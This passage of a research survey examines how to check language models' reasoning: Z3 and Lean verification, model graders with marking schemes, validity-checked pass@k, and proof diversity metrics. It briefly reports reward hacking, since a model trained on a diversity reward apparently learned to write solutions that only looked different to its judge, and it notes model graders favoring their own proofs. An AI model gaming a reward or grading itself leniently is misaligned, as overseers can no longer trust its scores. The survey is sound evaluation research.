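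The checker handles only chains of "if ... then" statements. It has no rule for line (a) of the short proof, which replaces one half of an "or", and none for line (e), which uses modus tollens. The parser also couldn't read FOLIO's more natural sentences.

### Translating prose into logic

A language model can translate freer text. Pei, Du and Jin (2025), in *FoVer*, had a model turn a passage into a short program that states its premises and conclusions as formulas. Z3, the logic program that Ansari and Liza used, then tests whether the conclusion follows. It relies on a simple equivalence. If p stands for all the premises and q for the conclusion, then

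p implies q exactly when "p and not q" is impossible.

For the LaLaurie House problem, Z3 would search for a situation in which all five premises hold and the house is, say, a skyscraper. Since there isn't one, the premises imply that the house is not a skyscraper.

Pei and colleagues compared this method with asking the same models directly. On ProofWriter and FOLIO, the task was to decide whether a conclusion was true, false or unknown. On the other two tests, from the REVEAL dataset, the task was to decide whether a model's written argument supported its conclusion.

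| Test | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with Z3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Z3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter, artificial puzzles | 43.5% | 89.5% | 54.5% | 91.0% |
| FOLIO | 72.4% | 70.9% | 75.4% | 75.9% |
| REVEAL, questions about concrete facts | 55.0% | 74.2% | 64.2% | 78.3% |
| REVEAL, more abstract questions | 79.2% | 59.2% | 75.8% | 68.3% |

Z3 almost never fails at the logic, so the differences between the rows mostly reflect the translation. The method works very well on the puzzles, which use a few fixed sentence patterns, but brings almost no benefit on FOLIO. The abstract questions include phrases such as "longer than every number discovered in Pi", which has no single obvious translation.

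Some translation failures are easy to notice because the program doesn't run. With GPT-4o, this happened to 28% of the programs for the abstract questions, often because the model had mixed up types of object, such as people and places. Pei and colleagues counted these failures as errors. Among the programs that did run, 82.6% gave the right verdict.

A translation that runs but changes the meaning is more dangerous, because Z3 then rigorously checks a different argument. "Either ... or" is an obvious risk, since the translator has to decide whether it allows both. The translator may also add premises, which Pei and colleagues deliberately allowed because ordinary arguments leave things unsaid. In one FOLIO problem, the formulas include the premise that Lily is a customer but the English text doesn't, so a solver needs to assume it.

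Adding premises raised accuracy on FOLIO and REVEAL. But if a model's proof fails because it relies on an unstated assumption, a translator could make it pass by supplying that assumption. Pei and colleagues' program rejects a translation that lists the conclusion as background knowledge, and they found no case of this. The program can't detect a less obvious assumption that would also make the proof pass.

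For problems like FOLIO's, the method tests only whether the conclusion follows from the premises, so it would approve any LaLaurie proof that reached the right conclusion, however bad the steps in between. To check the proof, a researcher would have to run the test on every step, as Ansari and Liza did. Even then, a step can fail because the translation is wrong, as in some of the failures they examined by hand.

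An independent check of this kind can expose errors in a dataset. With both models, Pei and colleagues' method gave True for a FOLIO conclusion labelled False. The conclusion was an "if ... then" statement whose halves were both false. Such a statement is true in standard logic, so a grader who trusted the label would have marked a correct answer wrong.

### Writing the proof in a formal language

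If the model writes its proof in a formal language from the start, the proof needs no translation. A proof assistant such as Lean checks each step and accepts any route its rules allow, including proof by cases and proof by contradiction. The main remaining question is whether the formal statement means the same as the original problem. This matters for FOLIO, given how many wrong formulas Brunello and colleagues found.

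To check a model's prose proofs in Lean, researchers must first translate them. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) calls automatic translation of such proofs brittle and grades the prose itself. A translation can fail even when the original proof is correct, and it can succeed when the original has a gap, because Lean's automatic tactics or the translator may fill it.

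### Grading prose with a marking scheme

Ma and colleagues collected 145 problems from six mathematics competitions held between 2022 and 2025. Three models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) each wrote a proof of every problem, which gave 435 proofs. Five people with experience in top competitions graded them from 0 to 7.

For each problem, the human graders used a marking scheme that Gemini had written from the reference solutions. Ma and colleagues told them to treat it as a guide to the expected solution and to give credit for valid alternatives. Two or more people graded 41% of the proofs, and their scores were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

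The researchers then had six models grade the same proofs, varying the information the models received. This table shows the results for o3, the best grader overall, and the average error for DeepSeek-R1.

| What the grader received besides the proof | o3, average error in points | o3, within one point | o3, average over-scoring | DeepSeek-R1, average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The problem only | 1.68 | 49.5% | 0.92 | 2.84 |
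| Reference solutions | 1.33 | 65.3% | 0.48 | 2.74 |
| Marking scheme | 1.07 | 72.8% | −0.38 | 1.30 |
| Both | 0.96 | 76.5% | −0.01 | 1.36 |

The marking scheme helped more than the reference, and for DeepSeek-R1 the reference added almost nothing. RefGrader, the five-step grader that uses several human solutions, showed a similar pattern.

Without either aid, o3 was especially generous to weak proofs, over-scoring those that the experts had given 0 to 2 points by an average of 1.7 points. Some of this would happen with any inaccurate grader, because a grader can only err upward on a proof that deserves 0. But o3 also over-scored the whole set of proofs by almost a point on average, so it does seem to have been too lenient.

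Ma and colleagues measured the improvement with the model and the human graders using the same marking scheme. When o3 received a different scheme, even a second one that Gemini had written from the same instructions, it agreed less with the experts. Part of the improvement therefore came from knowing how the experts would divide up the points, which is different from recognizing a valid proof.

The researchers also compared flexible instructions, which told the grader to give equal credit for valid alternatives, with strict ones, which told it to penalize any departure from the scheme. o3 graded more accurately with the flexible version, with an average error of 0.96 points compared with 1.10 with the strict version. Gemini and o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, had slightly lower errors with the strict version.

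Ma and colleagues suggest that weaker graders need firmer guidance. A simpler explanation is that strict instructions lowered the scores of two models, Gemini and o4-mini, that were too generous. Both models' scores moved closer to the right level, with Gemini's average over-scoring falling from 0.63 to 0.32 points. But both became worse at telling better proofs from worse ones, as their rankings of the proofs for each problem agreed less well with the experts' rankings.

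The final grader, ProofGrader, uses o3 with both aids and flexible instructions, and takes the median of five attempts. Its average error was 0.93 points, compared with 0.98 for a single attempt. The researchers examined 50 proofs with large disagreements and found that ProofGrader sometimes gave credit for matching the structure of the marking scheme, even when a central claim was false. A marking scheme can therefore bring back some of the problems of comparing a proof with a reference.

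Some models also favored their own work. Gemini over-scored its own proofs by 1.42 points and slightly under-scored o3's, but o3 also scored its own proofs slightly too low. A bias toward its own work may have helped GPT-4 in the P-FOLIO experiment.

### How often do model graders pass a faulty proof?

In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), five models tried to prove 272 university-level statements from ten fields, including analysis, algebra and graph theory. Forty-eight human graders with doctoral-level training spent more than 1,000 hours on the proofs. Their instructions were to give full credit to any logically complete proof, even if it took a different approach from the reference proof.

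The scale had six scores from 0 to 1, and a proof passed with a score of at least 0.9. Two people graded each proof where possible, and a third settled disagreements. Seven models then graded the same proofs using a detailed marking scheme for each problem. The table shows three of these models. The harshness figures for GPT-5.2 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick follow from their other figures.

| Grader | Proofs passed | Share of faulty proofs passed | Share of good proofs failed |
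|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 67.7% | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% |

DeepSeek-V3's pass rate is closest to the experts', but partly because its mistakes cancel out. It passed about 40% of the faulty proofs and failed about an eighth of the good ones. The overall pass rate is therefore a poor guide to whether a grader is right about a particular proof. The experts had failed about one in six of the proofs that GPT-5.2 Pro passed.

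The errors also differed between fields. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick scored proofs 0.36 too high on average, on a scale of 0 to 1. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored them about 0.15 too low. Gonzalez and colleagues think the experts accepted proofs that left out standard steps, while the models marked them down for the omissions. Step size can thus affect a direct judgement of validity, just as it caused trouble for the entailment-tree metrics.

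Changing the marking scheme made little difference to how well GPT-5.2 Pro's scores matched the experts'. One scheme was based on general correctness, and the other included a penalty for advanced theorems that a course hadn't covered. The correlation was 0.69 with the general scheme and 0.67 with the course scheme. The experts had used only the general scheme, so the model's scores should have matched theirs less well if it had enforced the course scheme. The tiny drop suggests that the model mostly graded by its own standard.

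The model graders may have been less free than the human graders to accept other routes. One problem asks for a path through a network that visits a given series of large sets in order. The printed scheme gives full marks to a solution that builds up the set of points reachable at each stage, "or equivalent structures", which describes a method as well as a goal. Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that their study may undercount valid but unusual proofs.

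### When the reference misleads the grader

A reference can also make a grader reject correct work. The physicists Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) showed this in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* by deliberately giving graders wrong solutions. Three people had marked GPT-3.5's answers to 1,151 school and textbook questions. Five newer models then marked the same answers without a solution, with the correct solution, and with a false one. Another model made the false solutions by changing the correct answer, for instance by reversing its sign or multiplying it by ten.

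The table's first column gives the average error in the five models' average mark, as a share of the available marks. The other two columns count cases where all five models agreed and were completely wrong.

| Solution supplied | Average error | Wrong answers given full marks by all five | Correct answers given zero by all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7% | 13 | 9 |
| Correct | 8.3% | 2 | 12 |
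| False | 31.6% | not reported | 5, on multi-mark questions |

When given the false solutions, all five models gave no marks to five answers that deserved full marks. The questions were worth several marks each and the answers showed correct working, but the models followed the false solutions.

The models were partly following their instructions, which told them to mark strictly by comparison with the supplied solution, although they could give credit for an alternative method that was clearly correct. They also had to return a mark without writing out their reasoning. A grader with different instructions and time to check the physics might have been misled by fewer of the false solutions.

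Giving the models the correct solution nearly eliminated the cases where all five gave full marks to a wrong answer, but the number of correct answers that all five rejected rose from 9 to 12. Yeadon and colleagues found that the models rejected acceptable rounding and reasonable estimates. For example, on a question about how many yards longer a 100-meter soccer field is than a 100-yard football field, the stored answer is 9.4, and the models rejected 9.361.

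These figures roughly show how many errors a set of references can contain before it does more harm than good. If a share w of the references is wrong, the expected error is 8.3% + w × 23.3%. This reaches 12.7%, the error without a reference, when w is about 19%. FOLIO's rate of wrong truth values is well below that, at 8.4% in the part that Brunello and colleagues checked. Reference answers would still help on average if logic problems behaved like these physics questions and real errors did as much damage as the deliberate ones. But the wrong references would harm solvers who answered those problems correctly.

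Most of the physics questions were worth only one or two marks and had a definite answer. In *When LLMs Help*, Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied university students' proofs, where the choice of method matters more. They used 30 students' answers to a five-part question from a course on economics and computing. A graduate assistant, an undergraduate assistant and a system built on OpenAI's o3-mini graded each part.

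The two assistants chose the same grade for solution quality 87% of the time. The model agreed with the graduate assistant 67% of the time and with the undergraduate 63% of the time. On the last part, which built on the earlier ones, the assistants agreed on 93% of the submissions, but the model agreed with each of them on 33%.

The model was told twice, once partly in capital letters, that a student's solution didn't have to match the instructor's. It still sometimes gave a lower grade to a student whose approach differed significantly. It also penalized skipped steps that the course allowed. Mahinpei and colleagues don't say how often either happened, and the study covers one question and one fairly old model. But it shows that a model told to accept other approaches may still penalize them.

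They had a reason to include the instructor's solution. In earlier tests with other problems, it raised agreement with the human grader on solution quality from 35% to 40% for long answers, and agreement on short answers from 48% to 55%. The margins of error were about 20 points either way. Removing the reference could stop some unfair deductions but make the grading worse overall.

### Does grading the same proof many times help?

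Repeated grading can reduce random mistakes, but it can't correct an error that the grader makes every time. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, tested this on 48 solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They started from correct reference solutions and inserted errors that should lower the score by a known number of points. Two experts graded the results independently, and their scores were within one point of each other 85% of the time.

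The model graders received the reference and the marking scheme. Each graded every solution 16 times, and its most frequent score was the final one. The table shows the graders' average over-scoring, in points out of 7, using one of the three sets of instructions the researchers tried.

| Model | One attempt | Most frequent of 16 | MABGrader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 2.24 | 2.15 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.73 | 1.81 | −0.98 |
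| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.35 | 1.38 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.69 | −0.62 | −0.60 |

Voting changed the average by at most a tenth of a point. Three of the models graded far too generously under each of the three sets of instructions, while DeepSeek graded somewhat too harshly. The researchers used a low temperature of 0.1, so the 16 attempts were probably similar. More variety might have made voting more useful, but it wouldn't have removed a bias that all the attempts shared.

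The last column shows a method that Ospanov and colleagues designed. The model first argues for each of the eight possible scores, then rates how fair each argument is. After that, it keeps returning to the score with the highest value of

average rating + c × √(2 ln t / N)

where t is the number of the current round, N is the number of earlier tries for that score, and c controls how much the method explores. The second term is large for scores with few tries, so the model doesn't settle on one too early. With 16 rounds, this greatly reduced the over-scoring by Kimi and Gemini, though it made Qwen too harsh. Having to argue for low scores as well as high ones may have made the models look harder for errors, but the study doesn't isolate the cause.

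This test is difficult for graders that rely on resemblance, because each faulty solution follows the reference except for the inserted errors. The models gave too many points even though they were given the reference. The test doesn't measure how they would grade a valid proof by another route, because the set contained none.

### What should a grader take from a reference?

A reference seems to help a grader most by showing what a complete proof has to establish. This would explain why a marking scheme helped o3 and DeepSeek-R1 more than the solution it came from. A written solution mixes the necessary results with one person's way of reaching them, and a grader has to separate the two.

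For the LaLaurie House problem, the separation is easy. A proof has to show that the house is creepy, that it isn't a skyscraper and that it is a mansion. Rows D1 to D7 of P-FOLIO's proof are only one way to establish the second fact, so they don't belong on the list of required facts. A grader using only the three facts could accept the short proof, a proof by cases or a proof by contradiction. The list is correct only if "either ... or" means that both can't be true, so the solver needs to know that.

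If the truth value is Unknown, a grader could check the solver's two situations, one where the conclusion is true and one where it is false, against the premises without a reference proof. This would be especially useful for P-FOLIO, because Ansari and Liza found hardly any human derivations for such problems.

People still need to check some of the grades, and disagreement between model graders can help them choose which. When Yeadon and colleagues had five models mark the school and textbook questions without solutions, the 20% of answers with the widest spread of marks contained 59% of the total error. The spread was much less informative for longer university exam questions. Several graders may make the same mistake on a full proof, so people should also check a random sample of the proofs on which the models agree.

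## What does pass@k show when every chain is checked for validity?

Many pass@k scores in mathematics and logic depend only on the final answer, which a program can check easily. A model can then pass a problem with a guess or a flawed chain, and this becomes more likely as k rises. Pass@k by validity gives no credit for these passes, but it requires checking every chain that reached the right answer. There are often thousands of these chains, and another model usually judges them.

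### Right answers without proofs

A model that picks one of FOLIO's three truth values at random is wrong two thirds of the time, so the chance that at least one of five guesses is right is 1 − (2/3)^5, or 86.8%. The table compares this guesser with a model that always writes a valid proof for half of the problems and guesses on the rest.

| Chains per problem (k) | Guesser, right answer | Half proved, right answer | Half proved, valid chain |
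|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 50% |
| 5 | 86.8% | 93.4% | 50% |
| 10 | 98.3% | 99.1% | 50% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 50% |

With one sample, the second model gets about as many answers right as GPT-4 did in P-FOLIO (65.2%). With 20 samples, its score is almost the same as the guesser's, although it can prove half of the problems and the guesser can prove none.

Numbers are harder to guess, but a large k makes up for this. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guesser would hit the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts on about 64% of problems. A model can often narrow down the options and guess better than that, but it may also repeat the same wrong guess, in which case more samples don't help.

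Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Beyond Pass@k: Breadth-Depth Metrics for Reasoning Boundaries* (unrelated to Jiang and colleagues' paper of the same short title). An ordinary 7-billion-parameter model solved every problem in a set of probability problems at least once in 8,192 attempts. But the set has only 30 different answers, so someone guessing at random among those 30 would need 136 attempts to have a 99% chance of getting any given problem right.

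### The dispute over reinforcement learning

These inflated scores matter in a dispute about how models learn to reason. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model writes several solutions to each problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes solutions with correct answers more likely. The base model is the model before this training.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models of up to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one sample, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a base model led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made models better at finding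 solutions they could already produce but reduced the range of problems they could solve.

Base models' lead at large k could come from lucky guesses. To check, Yue and colleagues read the chains behind the right answers on the hardest problems the models solved, those with a success rate above zero but below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid chain on 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model on 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, excluding one problem on which the base model's reasoning was too incomplete to judge.

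Removing the guesses would have lowered the trained model's score slightly more than the base model's, so this check gives no sign that guessing explains the base model's lead. But the check covers few problems, and finding one valid chain for a problem doesn't show how many of its other right answers came from flawed chains. If valid chains are much rarer than right answers, pass@k at moderate k is still too high. Yue and colleagues also found that the base model leads in code, where a program has to pass unit tests and guessing is much harder.

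### Requiring a valid chain as well

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) disagreed in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They proposed CoT-Pass@K (CoT stands for "chain of thought"), in which a sample passes only if its answer is right and a judge approves its reasoning. It uses the usual pass@k estimator but counts only the right answers with approved chains. If 6 of 20 samples have the right answer but only one of those has an approved chain, pass@5 is 87.1% and CoT-Pass@5 is 25.0%.

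The judge was DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. It had to look for missing steps and errors in calculation, logic and concepts before answering yes or no. It judged each chain three times, and Wen and colleagues combined the verdicts using three different rules. The last two columns show how the rules differ if the judge is wrong 10% of the time and its mistakes are independent.

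| Rule | "Yes" verdicts needed | Flawed chains approved | Valid chains rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 1 of 3 | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Majority | 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All | 3 of 3 | 0.1% | 27.1% |

Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B, a base model, with a version that other researchers had trained using RLVR. On ordinary pass@K, the base model caught up with the trained one or overtook it as K grew. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead at every K up to 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. Training had a less clear benefit on MATH-500 and AMC23, two sets of easier competition problems, and no benefit on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest that Minerva's physics problems and free-form answers were too different from the training data. They published the results as curves without a table of scores, so the gaps are hard to measure exactly.

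One of their examples shows how a flawed chain can reach the correct answer. An AIME problem concerns rhombuses whose corners lie on a hyperbola and whose diagonals cross at the origin. It asks for the greatest number that is less than BD² for every such rhombus, where BD is one of the diagonals. The base model wrongly assumed that the rhombus was a square, which should have given 960. It then put a corner in the wrong place, which halved the result to 480, the correct answer.

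### Does rewarding answers improve the reasoning?

Wen and colleagues also have a theoretical argument that rewarding right answers favors valid chains. Let p be the share of chains that are valid, α the chance that a valid chain ends in the right answer, and β the chance that a flawed one does. GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm, scores each solution by how far its reward is above or below the average for that problem, divided by the standard deviation σ. With enough samples, the average scores are

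valid chains: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

flawed chains: −p(α − β)/σ

If α is greater than β, valid chains score above zero on average and become more likely, while flawed ones become less likely. But an individual flawed chain with the right answer gets the same score as a valid one. With three possible answers, random guessing gives a β of about a third.

The argument also fails if the answer doesn't depend on the chain, because α and β are then equal and both averages are zero. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They trained a small model on 40 reasoning tasks and cut its chains short at different points to see whether its answer changed. On 19 of the tasks, the answer came to depend less on the chain during training. On tasks where, by the end of training, the chains had little effect on the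 answer and were hard for another model to follow, training the model to answer without any chain worked about as well.

Yu and colleagues show that better answers don't have to come from better chains, although they didn't measure whether the chains were valid. A model can also write a valid proof of something it already knows. Answers did reliably become more dependent on the chain on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points, so the theory may hold better where the model needs to reason.

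### What does the judge notice?

CoT-Pass@K depends on a judge that can recognize flawed reasoning. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) tested this in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* by damaging 720 correct solutions to problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese. In one kind of damage, they slightly changed a number in the middle of the chain and left the answer alone.

| Judge | Unaltered solutions approved | Solutions with one wrong number approved |
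|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 93% | 93% |
| Qwen3.6 | 98% | 98% |
| Wen and colleagues' judge | 90% | 92% |

Deleting the last quarter of the chain also made little difference. V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 rejected far more solutions when the final answer was wrong, but they rejected fewer when the same wrong number appeared throughout the chain. The judge that Wen and colleagues used approved most of the wrong answers too.

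These errors were subtle. If one number is wrong but the steps around it use the right one, a human grader might forgive it as a slip. A long chain may also reach its result well before the last quarter, with only checks after that. The judges could therefore miss both kinds of damage and still catch a mistake such as assuming that every rhombus is a square.

Taşaltı and colleagues also measured how much the judge changes the scores. With Qwen3.6 as the judge, CoT-Pass@k averaged 19.7 points below pass@k for Qwen2.5 models, but only 4.1 points below for newer models. They attribute the smaller gap to judges that mostly follow the final answer. But a perfect judge would also find fewer flaws in better models' work, so the damaged solutions are stronger evidence against the judges than the smaller gap is.

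The judge rejected many chains from the older models, including the base model that Wen and colleagues tested. Some of those chains were clearly flawed, like the rhombus solution. Others may only have been too brief, since the judge was instructed to count missing steps as an error. Wen and colleagues checked some of the hardest cases by hand, but they present examples instead of separate error rates for the base and trained models. Without those rates, we can't tell how much of the trained model's lead comes from valid reasoning and how much from fuller explanations.

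### A test that guesses can't pass

Lean avoids the problem because it checks every step of a formal proof. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) used GRPO to train a model to write Lean proofs on 9,600 theorems, then tested it on 200 others. Training greatly improved pass@k for k up to 16, but at larger k, up to 512, the trained model did worse than the original.

Guessing can't explain this reversal, since every success was a valid proof. The experiment covers one fairly small model and one set of theorems, so it doesn't refute Wen and colleagues' results on AIME. But it shows that RLVR can lower pass@k at large k even when only valid proofs count.

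He et al. found that GRPO mostly reinforced proofs that were already likely and rarely raised the probability of the least likely correct ones. These unlikely proofs matter most at large k. If the chance of generating a correct proof rises from 1/512 to 1.2/512, pass@1 hardly changes, but pass@512 rises from 63% to 70%. They therefore reduced the reward for correct proofs that the model was already likely to write. This improved results at large k but slightly worsened them for one or two attempts.

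Later studies suggest that training adds some abilities and removes others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that some became solvable within 256 attempts for the first time. More stopped being solvable within that limit as training went on, which hid the gains in the overall score. When training used only problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses to problems where correct solutions are rare, because training can settle on a wrong approach before the model samples a correct one.

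It may be impossible to separate new abilities from better use of old ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that a model's chance of solving a problem is the product of its chances of getting each step right. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. Its chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts is about 0.02%. If training raises the success rate per step to 80%, that chance becomes 95%, although the model has learned no new kind of step.

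### Rare success and reliable success

A problem that a model solves once in 256 attempts counts as much towards pass@256 as one it solves every time. Dragoi and colleagues propose Cover@τ, the share of problems on which at least a fraction τ of the model's samples are correct. The table applies it to three imaginary models, the first two from their example.

| Success rate per attempt | Pass@1 | Pass@10 | Pass@100 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
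|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on every problem | 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | 100% | 0% |
| 100% on half the problems, 0% on the rest | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5% on every problem | 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% | 0% | 0% |

At k = 100, the third model scores almost twice as high as the second, even though it fails 19 out of 20 attempts at every problem.

Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ:

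pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k − 1) × Cover@τ dτ

At k = 1, all values of τ have equal weight. At k = 100, values below 5% have 99.4% of the weight, so the score depends almost entirely on whether the model succeeds occasionally.

The threshold can change which training method looks best. On a set of integration problems, Dragoi and colleagues found that GRPO had the highest Cover@0.2, at 66.0%, compared with 60.0% for PPO, an older algorithm. PPO led on Cover@0.8, with 55.7% to GRPO's 48.7%. The method from He and colleagues, which rewards unlikely solutions, scored below the untrained model at both thresholds, so its success with Lean proofs didn't carry over to this task.

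Cover@τ is useful only if τ is above the success rate of guessing. A blind guesser is right a third of the time on FOLIO's problems, so with enough samples it gets a perfect Cover@0.2. Even a high threshold doesn't guarantee sound reasoning, because a model that always answers True is always right on problems whose answer is True. To measure reliable reasoning, researchers would have to count valid chains instead of right answers.

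### k proofs, or one proof written k ways?

A model that writes 20 valid proofs of the LaLaurie House problem passes at k = 20 whether it uses one approach or several. Lee, Kim and colleagues, who tested whether GPT-5.2 can tell approaches apart, used its judgements to define cov@N. This is the expected number of distinct approaches among N correct solutions. If the model uses approach i in a share q_i of its correct solutions, and the samples are independent, then

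cov@N = Σ [1 − (1 − q_i)^N]

They measured it before and after training two small models with GRPO:

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@32 | Cov@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, base | 15.2% | 60.3% | 2.30 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained | 27.8% | 64.4% | 1.79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 19.1% | 66.5% | 1.96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained | 37.1% | 71.7% | 1.76 |

The trained models solved more problems within 32 attempts but used fewer approaches. However, the pass@k results come from OlympiadBench, while the cov@16 results come from 150 MATH problems that every version of the smaller model could solve at least 16 times.

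A model's cov@16 can fall without the model losing an approach. If a model uses three approaches in 90%, 5% and 5% of its solutions, cov@16 is 2.12. If the shares change to 95%, 2.5% and 2.5%, it falls to 1.67. Some of the decline could also come from the model writing fewer flawed chains. "Correct" here means only that the final answer was right, so a flawed chain can count as an extra approach.

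Rewarding variety directly didn't solve the problem. Lee and colleagues trained the smaller model with a reward for solutions that another language model judged to use different approaches. When GPT-5.2, which played no part in the training, judged the solutions, cov@16 was between 1.43 and 1.50, lower than with GRPO alone. The model had apparently learned to write solutions that looked different to the training judge.

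Nikolaou suggests reporting "distinct-proof@k" beside pass@k for formal proofs, to show whether k samples contain k different proofs or one proof written k ways. But Nikolaou warns that models will exploit any measure used as a reward. If the measure is sensitive to step size, for instance, a model can score higher just by splitting its lemmas. Nikolaou therefore recommends counting a proof as new only if it differs in several respects.

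Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, have already compared models by the variety of their proofs. Their benchmark, ProofRank, uses 119 problems for this, each with at least three known human methods. Each model writes four solutions per problem. A language model removes those with a wrong answer or an incomplete argument, and groups the rest by method. The score is the entropy

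H = −Σ P_j log P_j

where P_j is the share of the model's remaining solutions that use method j. Four solutions by one method give 0, an even split between two methods gives 0.69, and four different methods give 1.39. A model with only one correct solution always gets 0, so the score partly depends on accuracy.

Even so, the most accurate models weren't the most varied. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 93.4% of ProofRank's problems and DeepSeek-V3.2 only 47.9%, but DeepSeek had the highest rating for variety. Its lead in variety over GPT-5.6 Sol is modest, as the ratings imply that it would win about 61% of direct comparisons between the two, counting a tie as half a win.

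The validity check affects this ranking. When Petrov and colleagues included incorrect solutions, GPT-5.6 Sol's variety rating fell by 133 points, while the rating of Step-3.5-Flash, a much less accurate model, rose by 203 points and became the highest.

How researchers ask for variety matters even more. Asking for several methods in one response, instead of sampling separate solutions, raised the average number of distinct methods per problem from 1.78 to 2.39 but lowered accuracy by a median of 11 points. The models' ranking for variety was almost unrelated to the earlier one (rank correlation 0.07).
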